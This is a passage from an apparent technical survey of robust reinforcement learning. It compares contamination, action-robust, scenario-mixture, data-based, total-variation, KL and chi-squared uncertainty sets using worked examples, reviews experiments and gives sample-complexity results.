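Q⁻(s,u) ← (1−α)Q⁻(s,u) + α [ −r(s,u) + γ max over u' of Q⁻(x',u') ]

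(Hwang and Hong's printed update omits γ here, although their definition of these values includes it. Without γ, the values could grow without limit in a task that never ends.) The robust agent's update is

Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α [ r(s,a) + γ(1−R)V(s') + γR V(x') ]

Here V is still the robust agent's value estimate. The pessimistic agent supplies only the state x', and its values never enter the robust agent's table.

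In the cliff example with γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, suppose both agents are at x. The robust agent walks to the goal, which is worth 0. The pessimistic agent values the cliff at +100, so it steps over the edge. The robust target is −1 + 0.09 × (−100) = −10, the same as in ARQ-Learning. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the method stores two tables of 10,000 entries each and doesn't need the million-entry record of neighbours.

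Originally the two agents could move through the simulator separately, but in Hwang and Hong's experiments the pessimistic agent then explored too little. Its objective often led it to end an episode early, for instance by crashing, so it rarely saw the states that the robust agent visits later in an episode. Hwang and Hong therefore reset the pessimistic agent to the robust agent's state before every step, a technique they call state sharing.

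State sharing requires a simulator that can try two actions from the same state, for instance by saving the state and restoring it. A physical robot cannot do this. The method also uses two simulated transitions per step, while ARQ-Learning needs one.

For larger problems, Hwang and Hong combine the idea with two standard deep learning methods, DQN and DDPG. DQN replaces the table of action values with a neural network and trains it on transitions stored in a buffer. PR-DQN has one such network for each agent, and each buffer entry contains both agents' actions, rewards and next states. DDPG handles continuous actions with two networks, one that chooses an action and one that estimates its value. PR-DDPG therefore has four networks, plus a slowly changing copy of each for computing the targets. Hwang and Hong suggest that the pessimistic agent would also work with other popular methods, including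 SAC, TD3 and PPO.

Other robust methods use a second agent differently. In RARL, the adversary interferes with the environment, for example by pushing the foot of a simulated hopping robot. *RRLS* (2024), a set of benchmark tasks for robust reinforcement learning, distinguishes between methods that can sample from the whole uncertainty set and methods that train only on nominal transitions. PR-DDPG has two agents but belongs to the nominal group, because the pessimistic agent never moves the robust agent and both use the unmodified simulator.

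The abstract of the journal version describes the algorithms as the first model-free robust algorithms for continuous states and actions. This is too broad, since RARL handled such tasks in 2017. A preprint by Hwang and Hong makes the narrower claim that no earlier deep method used the robust Bellman equation for R-contamination.

### When x' is not the worst neighbour

If the pessimistic agent's policy is fixed, the contaminated part of the robust update averages γR times the expected value of x'. The contaminating distribution q is then the nominal distribution for the pessimistic agent's action. This q is in the adjacent set but may not be its worst member, so once learning has converged, the robust agent's values can be too high but not too low.

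PRQ-Learning's values can be much too high when transitions are random. Suppose every action at x leads to the goal with probability 0.999 and into the cliff with probability 0.001. The adjacent set lets the adversary put its whole share R on the cliff, which makes the value of x about −10.1. But the pessimistic agent reaches the cliff only once in 1,000 attempts on average, whichever action it takes, so PRQ-Learning assigns x a value of −1.09, the same as ordinary Q-learning. ARQ-Learning would keep the cliff in its record after a single fall.

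The pessimistic agent also has a different objective. It looks for states where it could do the most damage if it stayed in control, but the robust Bellman equation uses the state with the lowest value for the robust agent, which will try to recover from there.

Suppose one action in a state leads to x, beside the cliff, and another leads to a muddy field, from which the total reward to the goal is −30 whatever the agent does. The pessimistic agent's value for x is −91, because it would step over the edge, and its value for the field is −30, so it goes to x. The robust agent's values are −10 for x and −30 for the field, so the field is the worst neighbour. The contaminated term should be 0.09 × (−30) = −2.7, but PRQ-Learning uses 0.09 × (−10) = −0.9. If the pessimistic agent chose between the two at random, the term would average −1.8, which is closer to the correct value.

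In some standard tasks, the opposite reward gives the pessimistic agent almost no guidance. FrozenLake normally gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so the pessimistic agent gets −1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Falling into a hole and walking across safe ice are equally good for it as long as it can still avoid the goal. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. The pessimistic agent therefore earns 1 per step for staying away from the top, which it can do from almost any position. With γ = 0.99, nearly every action has a value of 100 for it, so the values don't show which action would delay the robust agent most.

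Training the pessimistic agent to minimise the robust agent's value V(x') after a single step would remove the mismatch in objectives. When there are only a few actions and the simulator is deterministic, the robust agent can do without a second agent by trying every action from the current state and taking the lowest value. CartPole has two actions and MountainCar three, so this would take two or three simulated transitions per step, compared with two for PR-DQN. It would also have provided an exact answer to check the pessimistic agent against.

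### Experiments on grids and simulated robots

Hwang and Hong trained each agent in an unperturbed simulator and tested it in a perturbed one. For action perturbations, they with some probability replaced the agent's choice with a random action. For parameter perturbations, they changed the simulator's physical settings. They trained five instances of each algorithm, tested each one 100 times, and used two values of R for the robust methods. They plotted average reward with bands of half a standard deviation on either side, which makes the differences look clearer than full deviations would.

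On a FrozenLake grid without slipping, PRQ-Learning withstood random actions better than ordinary and robust Q-learning. In Cliff Walking, ordinary Q-learning took the shortest route, directly above the cliff. ARQ-Learning and PRQ-Learning learned routes further away, but robust Q-learning didn't. Hwang and Hong also plotted the state that each of their two methods treated as the worst neighbour of every cell, and the plots were almost the same.

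Robust Q-learning's failure here matches the earlier cliff example, where unrestricted contamination never favoured the longer route. Approximation error cannot explain the failure, because the method takes an exact minimum over a table. These grids are the clearest evidence that limiting jumps to neighbours changes behaviour as intended.

In the standard version of Cliff Walking, a contaminated transition can only return the agent to the start, without the penalty of 100, but the lost progress is enough to justify the detour. At the ten cells directly above the cliff, returning to the start instead of moving forward sets the agent back 3 to 12 steps. With R = 0.1, the expected loss along this route is about 7.5 steps, ignoring discounting and repeated falls. A route one row higher is only two steps longer, and a push there sets the agent back about two steps.

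The agreement between the two plots is a limited test of the pessimistic agent. Moves in Cliff Walking are deterministic, so the grid doesn't test random transitions. The difference in objectives also has no effect next to the cliff, because the most damaging action for the pessimistic agent there also leads to the worst neighbour for the robust one.

For continuous states, Hwang and Hong used classic control tasks, including CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and Pendulum, which has continuous actions. A later version adds robots simulated with the physics engine MuJoCo. Under perturbation, PR-DQN and PR-DDPG often earned more reward than DQN, DDPG and the unrestricted robust baselines, but only in some of the tasks and settings. The perturbations included changes in physical parameters, although the adjacent set is closer to a model of disturbed actions. Without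 perturbation, the ordinary methods sometimes did better, as is normal when training for robustness.

The additional agent also makes training slower. The table shows the training times for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot.

| Method | Training time in seconds | Relative to DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 11,400 | 1.0 |
| R-DDPG (unrestricted contamination) | 14,300 | 1.3 |
| PR-DDPG (pessimistic agent) | 28,600 | 2.5 |

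### Weak baselines and a random second agent

Hwang and Hong built R-DQN and R-DDPG because robust Q-learning had no deep version to compare with. Both need the lowest value over all states, which is impossible to compute exactly in a continuous space, so the researchers estimated it as the most extreme value in a buffer. The buffer held 960 entries in the classic control tasks.

This estimate is likely to be too low if the network's values are noisy. Suppose all states have the same true value and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The lowest of 960 estimates will then be about 3.2 too low on average. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, repeated updates multiply this error by γR/(1−γ) = 9.9, so the learned values end up about 32 too low. A constant error wouldn't change which action is best, but the minimum also fluctuates as new values enter the buffer, which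 adds noise to every target.

Poor results for R-DQN and R-DDPG may thus reflect the buffer as well as the uncertainty set. A better baseline, which requires no search for the lowest value, would have been ordinary DQN or DDPG with the discount factor reduced to γ(1−R), which is 0.891 in this example. In tasks that end, it would also need a constant added to each reward until the end to reproduce the uniform effect of contamination.

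Hwang and Hong also replaced the pessimistic agent with an untrained one that acted at random, and the robust agent did about as well as before. Training the second agent may therefore add little, in which case the improvement over DQN and DDPG must come mainly from including the values of other nearby states in the update, whether or not they are the worst ones.

The design of the action tests helps to explain this. With a uniformly random second agent, the robust agent learns to act well on average when a random action determines the next state with probability R. The tests under action perturbation create almost the same situation. The transitions are identical if R equals the probability of a random action, though the reward differs slightly because in the test it depends on the random action. A random second agent is therefore the natural choice for these tests, while a trained one prepares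 the robust agent for a harsher environment than it will meet. Training the second agent would show an advantage only in a test where the disturbances were chosen to do as much harm as possible.

### Later alternatives

More recent methods derive the bad next state from the robust agent's own values, which avoids the mismatch in objectives. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) does this for uncertainty sets based on relative entropy. In the worst case for these sets, each nominal transition probability is multiplied by a factor that falls exponentially as the value of the next state rises. The method approximates this reweighting with samples and can pass the results to any ordinary learning algorithm.

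*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) treats total variation sets in the tabular case. When the observed next state has a value above a threshold, the algorithm replaces it with a fixed state in the update. The threshold is based on value estimates from an earlier stage of training and changes as those estimates improve. The algorithm learns from one continuous run of the simulator, without returning to a state to try another action, and uses memory proportional to the number of state-action pairs. Its sample bound is no larger than ordinary Q-learning's, up to logarithmic factors. Neither method solves the neighbour problem directly, because their uncertainty sets differ from the one in that problem.

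Hwang and Hong suggested extending their approach to offline learning, but state sharing would be difficult because recorded data usually contain only one action from each continuous state, leaving no transition for the pessimistic agent. *Relaxed Transition Kernels Can Cure Underestimation in Adversarial Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2025) takes a related approach, perturbing the policy and interpolating between nominal and adversarial dynamics. The method outperformed its baselines, especially on difficult robot-hand and maze tasks, but the experiments didn't test PR-DDPG.

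No one seems to have tested PR-DQN and PR-DDPG independently, so the evidence for the pessimistic agent comes mainly from Hwang and Hong's own experiments.

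## Contamination from adversarial actions, known scenarios or a data-based region

Hwang and Hong's pessimistic agent chooses an action rather than a state, so a contaminated transition always follows the nominal distribution of some action. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) had defined a robust problem this way four years earlier. A designer who knows more about the possible disturbances can instead limit q to a list of scenarios, and one who has data but no simulator can limit q to a region that contains most observations.

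### Adversarial actions

In the probabilistic action-robust process, the environment carries out the agent's action with probability 1−R and an adversary's action with probability R. Let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p̄(s'|s,a)V(s') be the value of actually carrying out action a. The robust Bellman equation is then

V(s) = (1−R) max over a of Q(s,a) + R min over b of Q(s,b)

The adversary's action takes effect only when the agent's doesn't, so the two choices don't interact. Tessler and colleagues use this to prove that the best policy needs no randomisation and that it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary commits first.

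An agent with few actions needs almost no extra computation. It keeps its usual table of action values and looks up the lowest entry for a state as well as the highest. In the earlier cliff example, with γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, walking from x to the goal is worth −1 and stepping over the edge is worth −91. State x is therefore worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−91) = −10, the same as under adjacent contamination.

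The adversary may also randomise, so q can be any mixture of the nominal distributions of the available actions. These distributions give positive probability only to neighbours of s, so the adjacent set contains every such mixture. If transitions are deterministic, each neighbour has an action that always leads to it, so the adversary can produce any distribution over N(s) and the two sets are identical.

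With random transitions, the action adversary can be much weaker. If every action at x carries the same small risk of a fall, the adversary cannot raise that risk, and neither could PRQ-Learning. But the action adversary minimises the same values that the agent maximises, so it doesn't share the pessimistic agent's mismatch in objectives. It would correctly choose the muddy field in the earlier example.

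Even when the transitions are identical, the worst-case values may differ because the adversary's action also determines the reward. This doesn't matter in the cliff example, where every step gives −1. But in Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, an adversarial action can impose the penalty of 100 for a fall, which adjacent contamination cannot. With R = 0.1, this lowers the expected reward by about 10 for each step beside the edge.

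The two models can also lead to different choices between immediate and delayed rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 0, and another gives no reward and leads to a state worth 1.15. With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the action-robust agent compares 1 with 1.04 and waits. Under adjacent contamination, the agent compares 1 with 0.93 and takes the immediate reward, because contamination reduces the weight of future value but not of the immediate reward.

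The designer only has to choose R, which may vary from state to state. But the model covers only disturbances that some action could have caused, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle every kind of worst case. Like the adjacent set, it gives an agent at x no reason to crawl instead of walk.

### Experiments from 2019 and 2023

Tessler and colleagues solve the process by repeating two steps. They solve an ordinary MDP to find the agent's best policy against the current adversary, and then switch the adversary to the action with the lowest value in each state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

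The version for simulated robots replaces the tables with neural networks based on DDPG. One network chooses the agent's action, a second chooses the adversary's, and a third estimates the value of the resulting mixture. During training, the simulator actually carries out the adversary's action with probability R. The method was tuned on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where values of R between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best. Experiments on the other robots used R = 0.1.

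In most of the MuJoCo tasks, the action-robust policies did better than ordinary DDPG when the robot's mass changed or random actions replaced some of the chosen ones. They often did better without any disturbance too, which is unexpected for a purely defensive policy. To find out why, Tessler and colleagues trained a version in which the adversary influenced the learning updates but never acted in the simulator. Most of the benefit disappeared, so the adversary's actions seem to have helped the agent explore. The full gain also required the robust update.

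Training the adversary more intensively than the agent lowered performance, although in theory the order of optimisation doesn't matter. On InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the method did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings from Hopper didn't suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

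*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method, ARRLC, with a bound on the number of samples it needs. The method is for tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every value, using the upper estimates to choose the agent's actions and the lower ones to choose the adversary's. With high probability, the gap between the two estimates at the starting state bounds how far the policy is from optimal, so the designer can tell when to stop training.

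For a small error ε, ARRLC needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this order even without an adversary. Liu and colleagues also give a version that doesn't estimate the transition probabilities, but its bound is larger by a factor of H², which is 10,000 for episodes of 100 steps.

ARRLC was trained with R = 0.2 on Cliff Walking and the inverted pendulum, and the learned policies were then disturbed with random actions or one fixed action. The fixed action was a step down towards the cliff in Cliff Walking and a push of 0.5 newtons to the left for the pendulum. ARRLC earned much more reward overall than a similar non-robust algorithm and learned faster than a robust temporal-difference method from 2019. These tests are milder than the case ARRLC is designed for, because a fixed action is easier to withstand than an adversary that picks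 the worst action in each state.

### Mixtures of known scenarios

A heavier load or a strong wind changes the effect of every action, and the original simulator may have no action that reproduces it. If the designer can simulate such conditions, they can serve as the contamination. Let P₁ to P_K be the transition probabilities in K scenarios. When the adversary may distribute the share R among them, the worst-case expectation is

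(1−R) Σ p̄(s'|s,a)V(s') + R min over k of Σ P_k(s'|s,a)V(s')

This requires K additional expectations for each state and action but no search over states. The contaminated term now depends on the action, so the agent can learn to choose safer actions. Suppose the designer adds a slippery scenario in which walking from x always ends in a fall and crawling never does. With R = 0.1, walking is worth −1 + 0.09 × (−100) = −10 and crawling is worth −2, so the agent crawls. Under adjacent contamination, walking was worth −10 and crawling −11, so the agent walked.

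Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, study a more general version in which the whole transition is a mixture of the scenarios:

p(s'|s,a) = Σ w_k P_k(s'|s,a), summing over scenarios k, with weights w from a permitted set W

The contamination form arises when one scenario is the nominal simulator and has a weight of at least 1−R. In the main model, the adversary must use the same weights for every action in a state. In the three-state example, this would protect the coin-flip policy by preventing the adversary from treating the two actions separately.

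One of their examples is a warehouse chain that faces low, normal or peak demand. A manager may know roughly how far the rate of orders could differ from the simulator's. This knowledge is hard to turn into a radius for a set based on relative entropy, because the same difference in the rate can correspond to very different radii. If the number of orders follows a Poisson distribution, raising the average from 1 to 2 gives a relative entropy of 0.39, while raising it from 100 to 101 gives 0.005. With scenarios, the manager can list the rates directly.

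However, the set excludes a season of steady medium demand unless the manager lists it. An equal mixture of Poisson distributions with averages of 5 and 15 has an average of 10 but a variance of 35, whereas a Poisson distribution with an average of 10 has a variance of 10. The adversary can also choose different weights in each state, so it can cause low demand whenever the shelves are full and peak demand whenever they are empty. No real season follows this pattern, and a policy that prepares for it may be too cautious even if every listed scenario is realistic.

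In another example, a drone flies through wind whose speed and direction vary around historical averages. There are infinitely many possible winds, so Li and colleagues draw K of them at random from the historical distribution and let the adversary change their weights by a limited amount. Under smoothness conditions, the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K and doesn't depend on the number of states. The drone's motion also includes normally distributed noise. This noise would make the adjacent set ineffective, but it isn't a problem here because the adversary can only choose among winds.

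### Learning with scenarios in continuous spaces

To evaluate a policy, Li and colleagues treat the adversary as a second learner that chooses a scenario in each state. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of each combination of state, action and scenario from a set of features, then shifts the adversary's weights towards scenarios that have had low values so far. It calculates these weights only for the states it visits, so it doesn't have to store them for every state.

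The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and only logarithmically with K, so going from 10 scenarios to 100 doubles the leading term. The bound depends much less favourably on the discount factor, because its constants together grow at least with the eighth power of the effective horizon, compared with the fifth power for tabular robust Q-learning.

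The accuracy also depends on the features. The guarantee covers only errors of at least 8/(1−γ) times the largest error of the features' best approximation. With γ = 0.99 and an approximation error of 0.01, the smallest error it covers is 8, when the highest possible value is 100. Li and colleagues also give a method for finding the best policy with on the order of 1/ε² samples. They use the warehouse and drone problems to explain the set, not to test the algorithms.

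Earlier guarantees for continuous states restricted the uncertainty set. One required that no transition be more than 1/γ times as likely as in the nominal environment. At γ = 0.99, the adversary could raise a transition's probability by only about 1% of its value, which excludes ordinary contamination.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a double-sampling set, which needs no list of scenarios. The simulator draws m next states for the same state and action, and the adversary picks one of them with probabilities close to equal. If the adversary may reassign a share R of the probability among the draws, the worst-case expectation becomes

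(1−R) Σ p̄(s'|s,a)V(s') + R × (the average, over repeated sets of m draws, of the lowest V among them)

The contaminating distribution q is then the distribution of the worst of m draws. Each update requires m simulated transitions, but the algorithm compares only m values, however large the state space is.

The adversary can choose only outcomes that the chosen action can produce, so the set gives no protection in a deterministic simulator. Rare accidents also stay rare. If an action leads to a fall with probability 0.1%, ten draws include a fall about 1% of the time, so with R = 0.1 the adversary can raise the probability of a fall only to 0.19%. Adjacent contamination would raise it to about 10%.

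Zhou and colleagues tested their learning method on simulated MuJoCo robots and a real wheeled robot. According to Li and colleagues, the method converges only if the uncertainty set has a diameter on the order of 1−γ, or about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. The scenario method has no such limit, but someone has to supply the scenarios.

### A region learned from data

Chen and colleagues use observations instead of a simulator to find the region that confines the contamination. Their method is for single-stage decisions.

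They first split the data into two parts. From one part they estimate the centre and spread of the outcomes, which give each possible outcome a score for how unusual it is. The region consists of all outcomes with a score below some threshold, and in the standard case it is an ellipsoid. The m observations in the other part determine the threshold. For the region to hold at least a share 1−τ of the training distribution with confidence 1−δ, it must include at least this share of the m observations:

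1 − τ + √( log(2/δ) / (2m) )

With m = 3,000, a region must include 97.5% of these observations to hold 95% of the distribution with 95% confidence. With fewer than 738 observations, the required share exceeds 100%, so no threshold guarantees this coverage. The guarantee holds for any distribution, provided the observations are independent.

The worst-case formula for a given decision keeps its usual form, but both parts now cover only the region:

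(1−R) × (average reward within the region) + R × (lowest reward within the region)

The average is over a reference distribution, which may be the data or a fitted model, after removing everything outside the region. If the region is an ellipsoid or a box, the lowest reward has a closed form for many common losses. The best decision then solves a linear or second-order cone program, which standard software can solve quickly.

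This objective ignores everything outside the region, so Chen and colleagues bound the remainder separately. In one case of their result, outcomes outside the region add at most the following to the expected loss:

M × √( (1−R)τ + R × (share of the contamination outside the region) )

where M is the root mean square loss after deployment. With R = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, this is 0.21M if all the contamination falls inside the region and 0.38M if it all falls outside. The designer cannot calculate M, or the share outside, from the training data. The bound therefore shows which quantities matter but doesn't provide a number before deployment. The training data don't reveal the true R either, and Chen and colleagues choose it by validation in their experiments on real data.

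In a simulated ordering problem with five products, Chen and colleagues added sudden surges in demand to 10% or 20% of the test cases. Their method gave the best trade-off between the average and variance of cost. Without surges, it was too cautious when R was large, but it did about as well as the best alternatives when R was well chosen. It took 1.3 seconds per run, compared with 1.7 to 3.6 seconds for methods based on relative entropy and 23.5 seconds for one based on the Wasserstein distance.

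They also trained linear models to predict house prices in eastern California and tested them in the west. Their method's average error was 107,000 dollars, compared with 123,000 for the best competing robust method, and the average of the worst 2% of errors fell from 265,000 to 239,000. They used separate regions for house features and prices, because a joint ellipsoid would have carried over the relation between features and price from the east. Their method also used a fitted model of the data, which the competitors didn't use, so the improvement may not come from contamination alone.

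**Online comments.** The last experiment uses CivilComments, a data set for detecting toxic comments. It divides comments into 16 groups by the identity they mention and their label. Chen and colleagues combined contamination with a scenario mixture, so the adversary may also change the proportions of the groups. The table shows the average accuracy over 20 runs. GroupDRO uses only the mixture of groups, and the filtered version uses the same region as Chen and colleagues' method but no contamination.

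| Method | Mean accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| GroupDRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| GroupDRO, filtered data | 76.8% | 45.3% |
| Groups and contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Filtering the data made almost no difference, so the improvement over GroupDRO must come from the contamination term or its effect on training. All methods used a linear classifier. Even the best worst-group accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

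### Regions for sequential decisions

Nobody seems to have shown that this method works for sequential transitions, and an obvious extension to an MDP would fail. Suppose a designer learns one region C of common states and limits q to C everywhere. The contaminated term becomes γR times the lowest value in C, which is the same for every state and action. By the derivation given earlier for the whole state space, the choice of C changes the reported value, but the best policy is still that of an ordinary problem with discount factor γ(1−R).

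The reported value may also be far too high. In the earlier disaster example, the hasty policy has a nominal value of −719 with γ = 0.99. If C contains only the safe state and R is 0.1, the policy's "worst-case" value is 117. Every contaminated transition leads to the safe state, so an agent in the disaster state escapes after about ten steps, although the nominal environment has no exit. The nominal transitions from the disaster state are no longer in the uncertainty set. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their setting by restricting the reference distribution to the region as well, but in an MDP that would remove the disaster from the model.

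The region would therefore have to vary with the current state and include the dangerous outcomes possible there. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, learning a separate region for each state-action pair would take at least 738 observations per region, or about 7.4 million transitions in total, in addition to those needed to fit the scores. Even then, each guarantee would hold with only 95% confidence, so about 500 of the 10,000 regions could be too small.

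## Sets defined by distance from the nominal transitions

Most other uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning contain every distribution within a chosen distance of the nominal one. The measure of distance determines whether the adversary can send the agent to states that have zero probability under the nominal model. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compare four common measures in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*. Total variation and Wasserstein distance allow this, while the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences do not.

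Suppose a delivery robot takes an action that leads to a loading dock, worth 10, with probability 0.9 and to a hallway, worth 5, with probability 0.1. The model also contains the bottom of a stairwell, worth −100, which this action never reaches in the simulator. The nominal probabilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the expected value of the next state is 9.5. Under contamination with R = 0.1, the worst-case expected value is 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.45.

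### Total variation

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Some papers leave out the half, so a radius of 0.2 in those papers is a radius of 0.1 here.

With a radius of 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of probability from the dock to the stairwell. The probabilities become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the expected value falls to −1.5. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the same pattern for small radii, where the worst case shifts probability from the best outcome to the worst. The loss is the radius times the difference between the two outcomes' values, here 0.1 × 110 = 11.

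Every R-contaminated distribution lies in the total variation set of radius R. If p = (1−R)p̄ + Rq, then p − p̄ = R(q − p̄), so the distance from p to p̄ is R times the distance from q to p̄. This is at most R, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The converse fails. If the dock has nominal probability 0.9 and R = 0.1, contamination can lower that probability only to 0.81, while the total variation set allows 0.8. Since the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, total variation is at least as pessimistic as contamination with the same R.

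Wang and Zou state this inclusion in Remark 1 of their 2021 paper but draw the opposite conclusion, that the total variation set is "less conservative" than theirs. They use costs instead of rewards, but the total variation set is still at least as conservative, because the maximum cost over a larger set cannot be lower. The practical difference is often small. It is 0.05 in the example, and it is zero when an action has only one nominal next state, because both adversaries then move probability R from that state to the worst one.

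### Adding bad outcomes and deleting good ones

The difference of 0.05 arises because contamination scales down the probabilities of all nominal outcomes by the same factor, whereas total variation lets the adversary remove probability from the best outcomes first.

Deletion can also define a set of its own. Chen and colleagues call it the reverse of contamination: it contains every p from which one can recover p̄ by mixing in a share R of something else. This is equivalent to an upper limit on each probability,

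p(s') ≤ p̄(s'|s,a)/(1−R) for every state s'

whereas contamination sets a lower limit of (1−R)p̄(s'|s,a). A nominal probability of zero stays at zero, so the adversary cannot use the stairwell. It does best by deleting the best 10% of nominal outcomes and rescaling the rest, which gives (0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 5)/0.9 = 9.44. In finance, this average over the worst 90% of outcomes is a conditional value at risk.

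Total variation combines the two operations. If p is within R of p̄, the two distributions share at least 1−R of their probability. One can take a part of this overlap with total weight exactly 1−R and rescale it to a distribution p̃, which satisfies the upper limit above. What remains of p has weight R and can be any distribution q, so p = (1−R)p̃ + Rq. The adversary chooses the worst p̃ and the worst q separately, so the worst case is

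(1−R) × (average after deleting the best share R) + R min V

In the example this is 0.9 × 9.44 − 10 = −1.5. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves the formula for general spaces, and Chen and colleagues give a second proof based on this decomposition.

The earlier derivation for contamination also applies to total variation, because adding a constant to all values adds the same constant to the trimmed average. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the robust policy is the best one for the discount factor γ(1−R) when the agent replaces the expected value of the next state with the trimmed average. The term R min V again affects only the reported value, so the stairwell lowers the robot's worst-case value by 10 but doesn't influence its choice of action.

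Trimming gives the robot some reason to prefer reliable outcomes. Suppose another action has the same reward and always leads to a state worth 9.47. An ordinary agent prefers the original action, with its average of 9.5, and so does an agent under contamination. Under total variation, the original action's average drops to 9.44, so the agent switches to the reliable action.

The effect on rare hazards is weak. In the earlier disaster example with γ = 0.99, an agent under total variation with R = 0.1 would accept the hasty action's 0.1% risk for 0.92 in extra reward per step, compared with 0.83 under contamination and about 10 for an ordinary agent. Contamination scales down the hazard's probability along with all the others, while total variation leaves it at its nominal value, but both shorten the horizon.

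A designer can keep total variation and rule out the stairwell by listing the permitted next states. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, include such a list in the model. If the list contains only the dock and the hallway, the worst case is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The designer then chooses the list and the radius separately, as Hwang and Hong do with the neighbouring set and R.

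Asadi and colleagues show that, for a fixed discount factor, an algorithm can solve the total variation case exactly, using a number of arithmetic operations that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone. The same holds if the set limits the largest change in any single probability. If it limits Euclidean distance, exact solution is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem for which finding a polynomial-time method has been open since 1976. This hardness matters little in practice, because repeatedly applying the robust Bellman equation still gives close approximations.

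### Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences compare p with p̄ through the ratio of their probabilities:

KL(p‖p̄) = Σ p(s') log( p(s')/p̄(s'|s,a) )

χ²(p‖p̄) = Σ ( p(s') − p̄(s'|s,a) )² / p̄(s'|s,a)

If p gives positive probability to a state where p̄ is zero, the ratio and the divergence are both infinite, so no set of finite radius contains p. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses this property in a proof, since it means that deterministic transitions stay deterministic inside a KL set. The adversary therefore cannot change the transitions of a deterministic simulator, such as the one in the earlier cliff example.

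Unlike KL(p‖p̄), the reversed divergence KL(p̄‖p) stays finite when p adds a new state. Every p in the contamination set satisfies p ≥ (1−R)p̄, so the ratio p̄/p is at most 1/(1−R) and KL(p̄‖p) is at most −log(1−R), or about 0.105 for R = 0.1. The likelihood sets of Nilim and El Ghaoui use this reversed order, so they can also include transitions to states that never appeared in the data.

In the robot example, the KL adversary can only move probability from the dock to the hallway. With a radius of 0.1, it raises the hallway's probability from 0.1 to 0.257, for a worst case of 8.72. A chi-squared set of the same radius allows 0.195, for a worst case of 9.03. This doesn't mean KL is more pessimistic in general, since, as Huang and colleagues point out, equal radii need not describe comparable changes. The worst case can't fall below 5 under either measure, and it reaches 5 at a KL radius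 of log 10 ≈ 2.3 or a chi-squared radius of 9.

Both worst cases reduce to a search over one number. For KL, it is

max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ log Σ p̄(s'|s,a) exp(−V(s')/λ) − λδ ]

where δ is the radius. For chi-squared, a common shortcut subtracts the square root of δ times the variance of V from the mean. Huang and colleagues warn that this needs extra conditions. At a radius of 16, for example, the shortcut gives 3.5 for the robot, although every state it can reach is worth at least 5.

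The agent needs a good estimate of the whole nominal distribution to use these formulas. Robust Q-learning's single-sample shortcut fails because a KL or chi-squared set around one observed state contains only that state. Averaging the results would give 9.5, the value without an adversary.

The sets differ most in how they treat rare outcomes. The table shows how much each adversary can raise a nominal probability when R and every radius are 0.1.

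| Nominal probability | Trimming | Chi-squared | KL | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| One in a million | 1.1 in a million | 0.03% | 1.2% | 10% |

Unlike a contamination set, a KL set can therefore make an agent more careful about a hazard in the simulator. In the disaster example, the careful action always keeps the agent safe, and the KL adversary cannot change that. But the adversary can raise the hasty action's risk from 0.1% to 3.7%. The agent would need about 375 in extra reward per step to accept that risk, compared with about 10 for an ordinary agent and about 110 for an agent using a chi-squared set.

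### How many samples each set needs

Researchers usually compare the statistical cost of the sets by assuming a generative model, a simulator that the agent can query for any state and action. For S states, A actions and an error of ε, ordinary reinforcement learning needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The strongest KL bounds come from Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, who also list the best results for other sets. For total variation with radius δ, the optimal order is

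SA/((1−γ)²ε²) × min( 1/δ, 1/(1−γ) )

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, this is a tenth of the ordinary requirement. A robust problem can be easier because its horizon is shorter. The term R min V is the same for every action, and the part that remains to be learned depends only on about the next 1/δ steps.

The same argument applies to contamination. With a generative model, the agent can solve the equivalent ordinary problem at discount factor γ(1−R). It must solve that problem more accurately, because γR/(1−γ) multiplies any error in the lowest value. The number of samples needed is then of order SA/((1−γ)²(1−γ(1−R))ε²), the same as for total variation.

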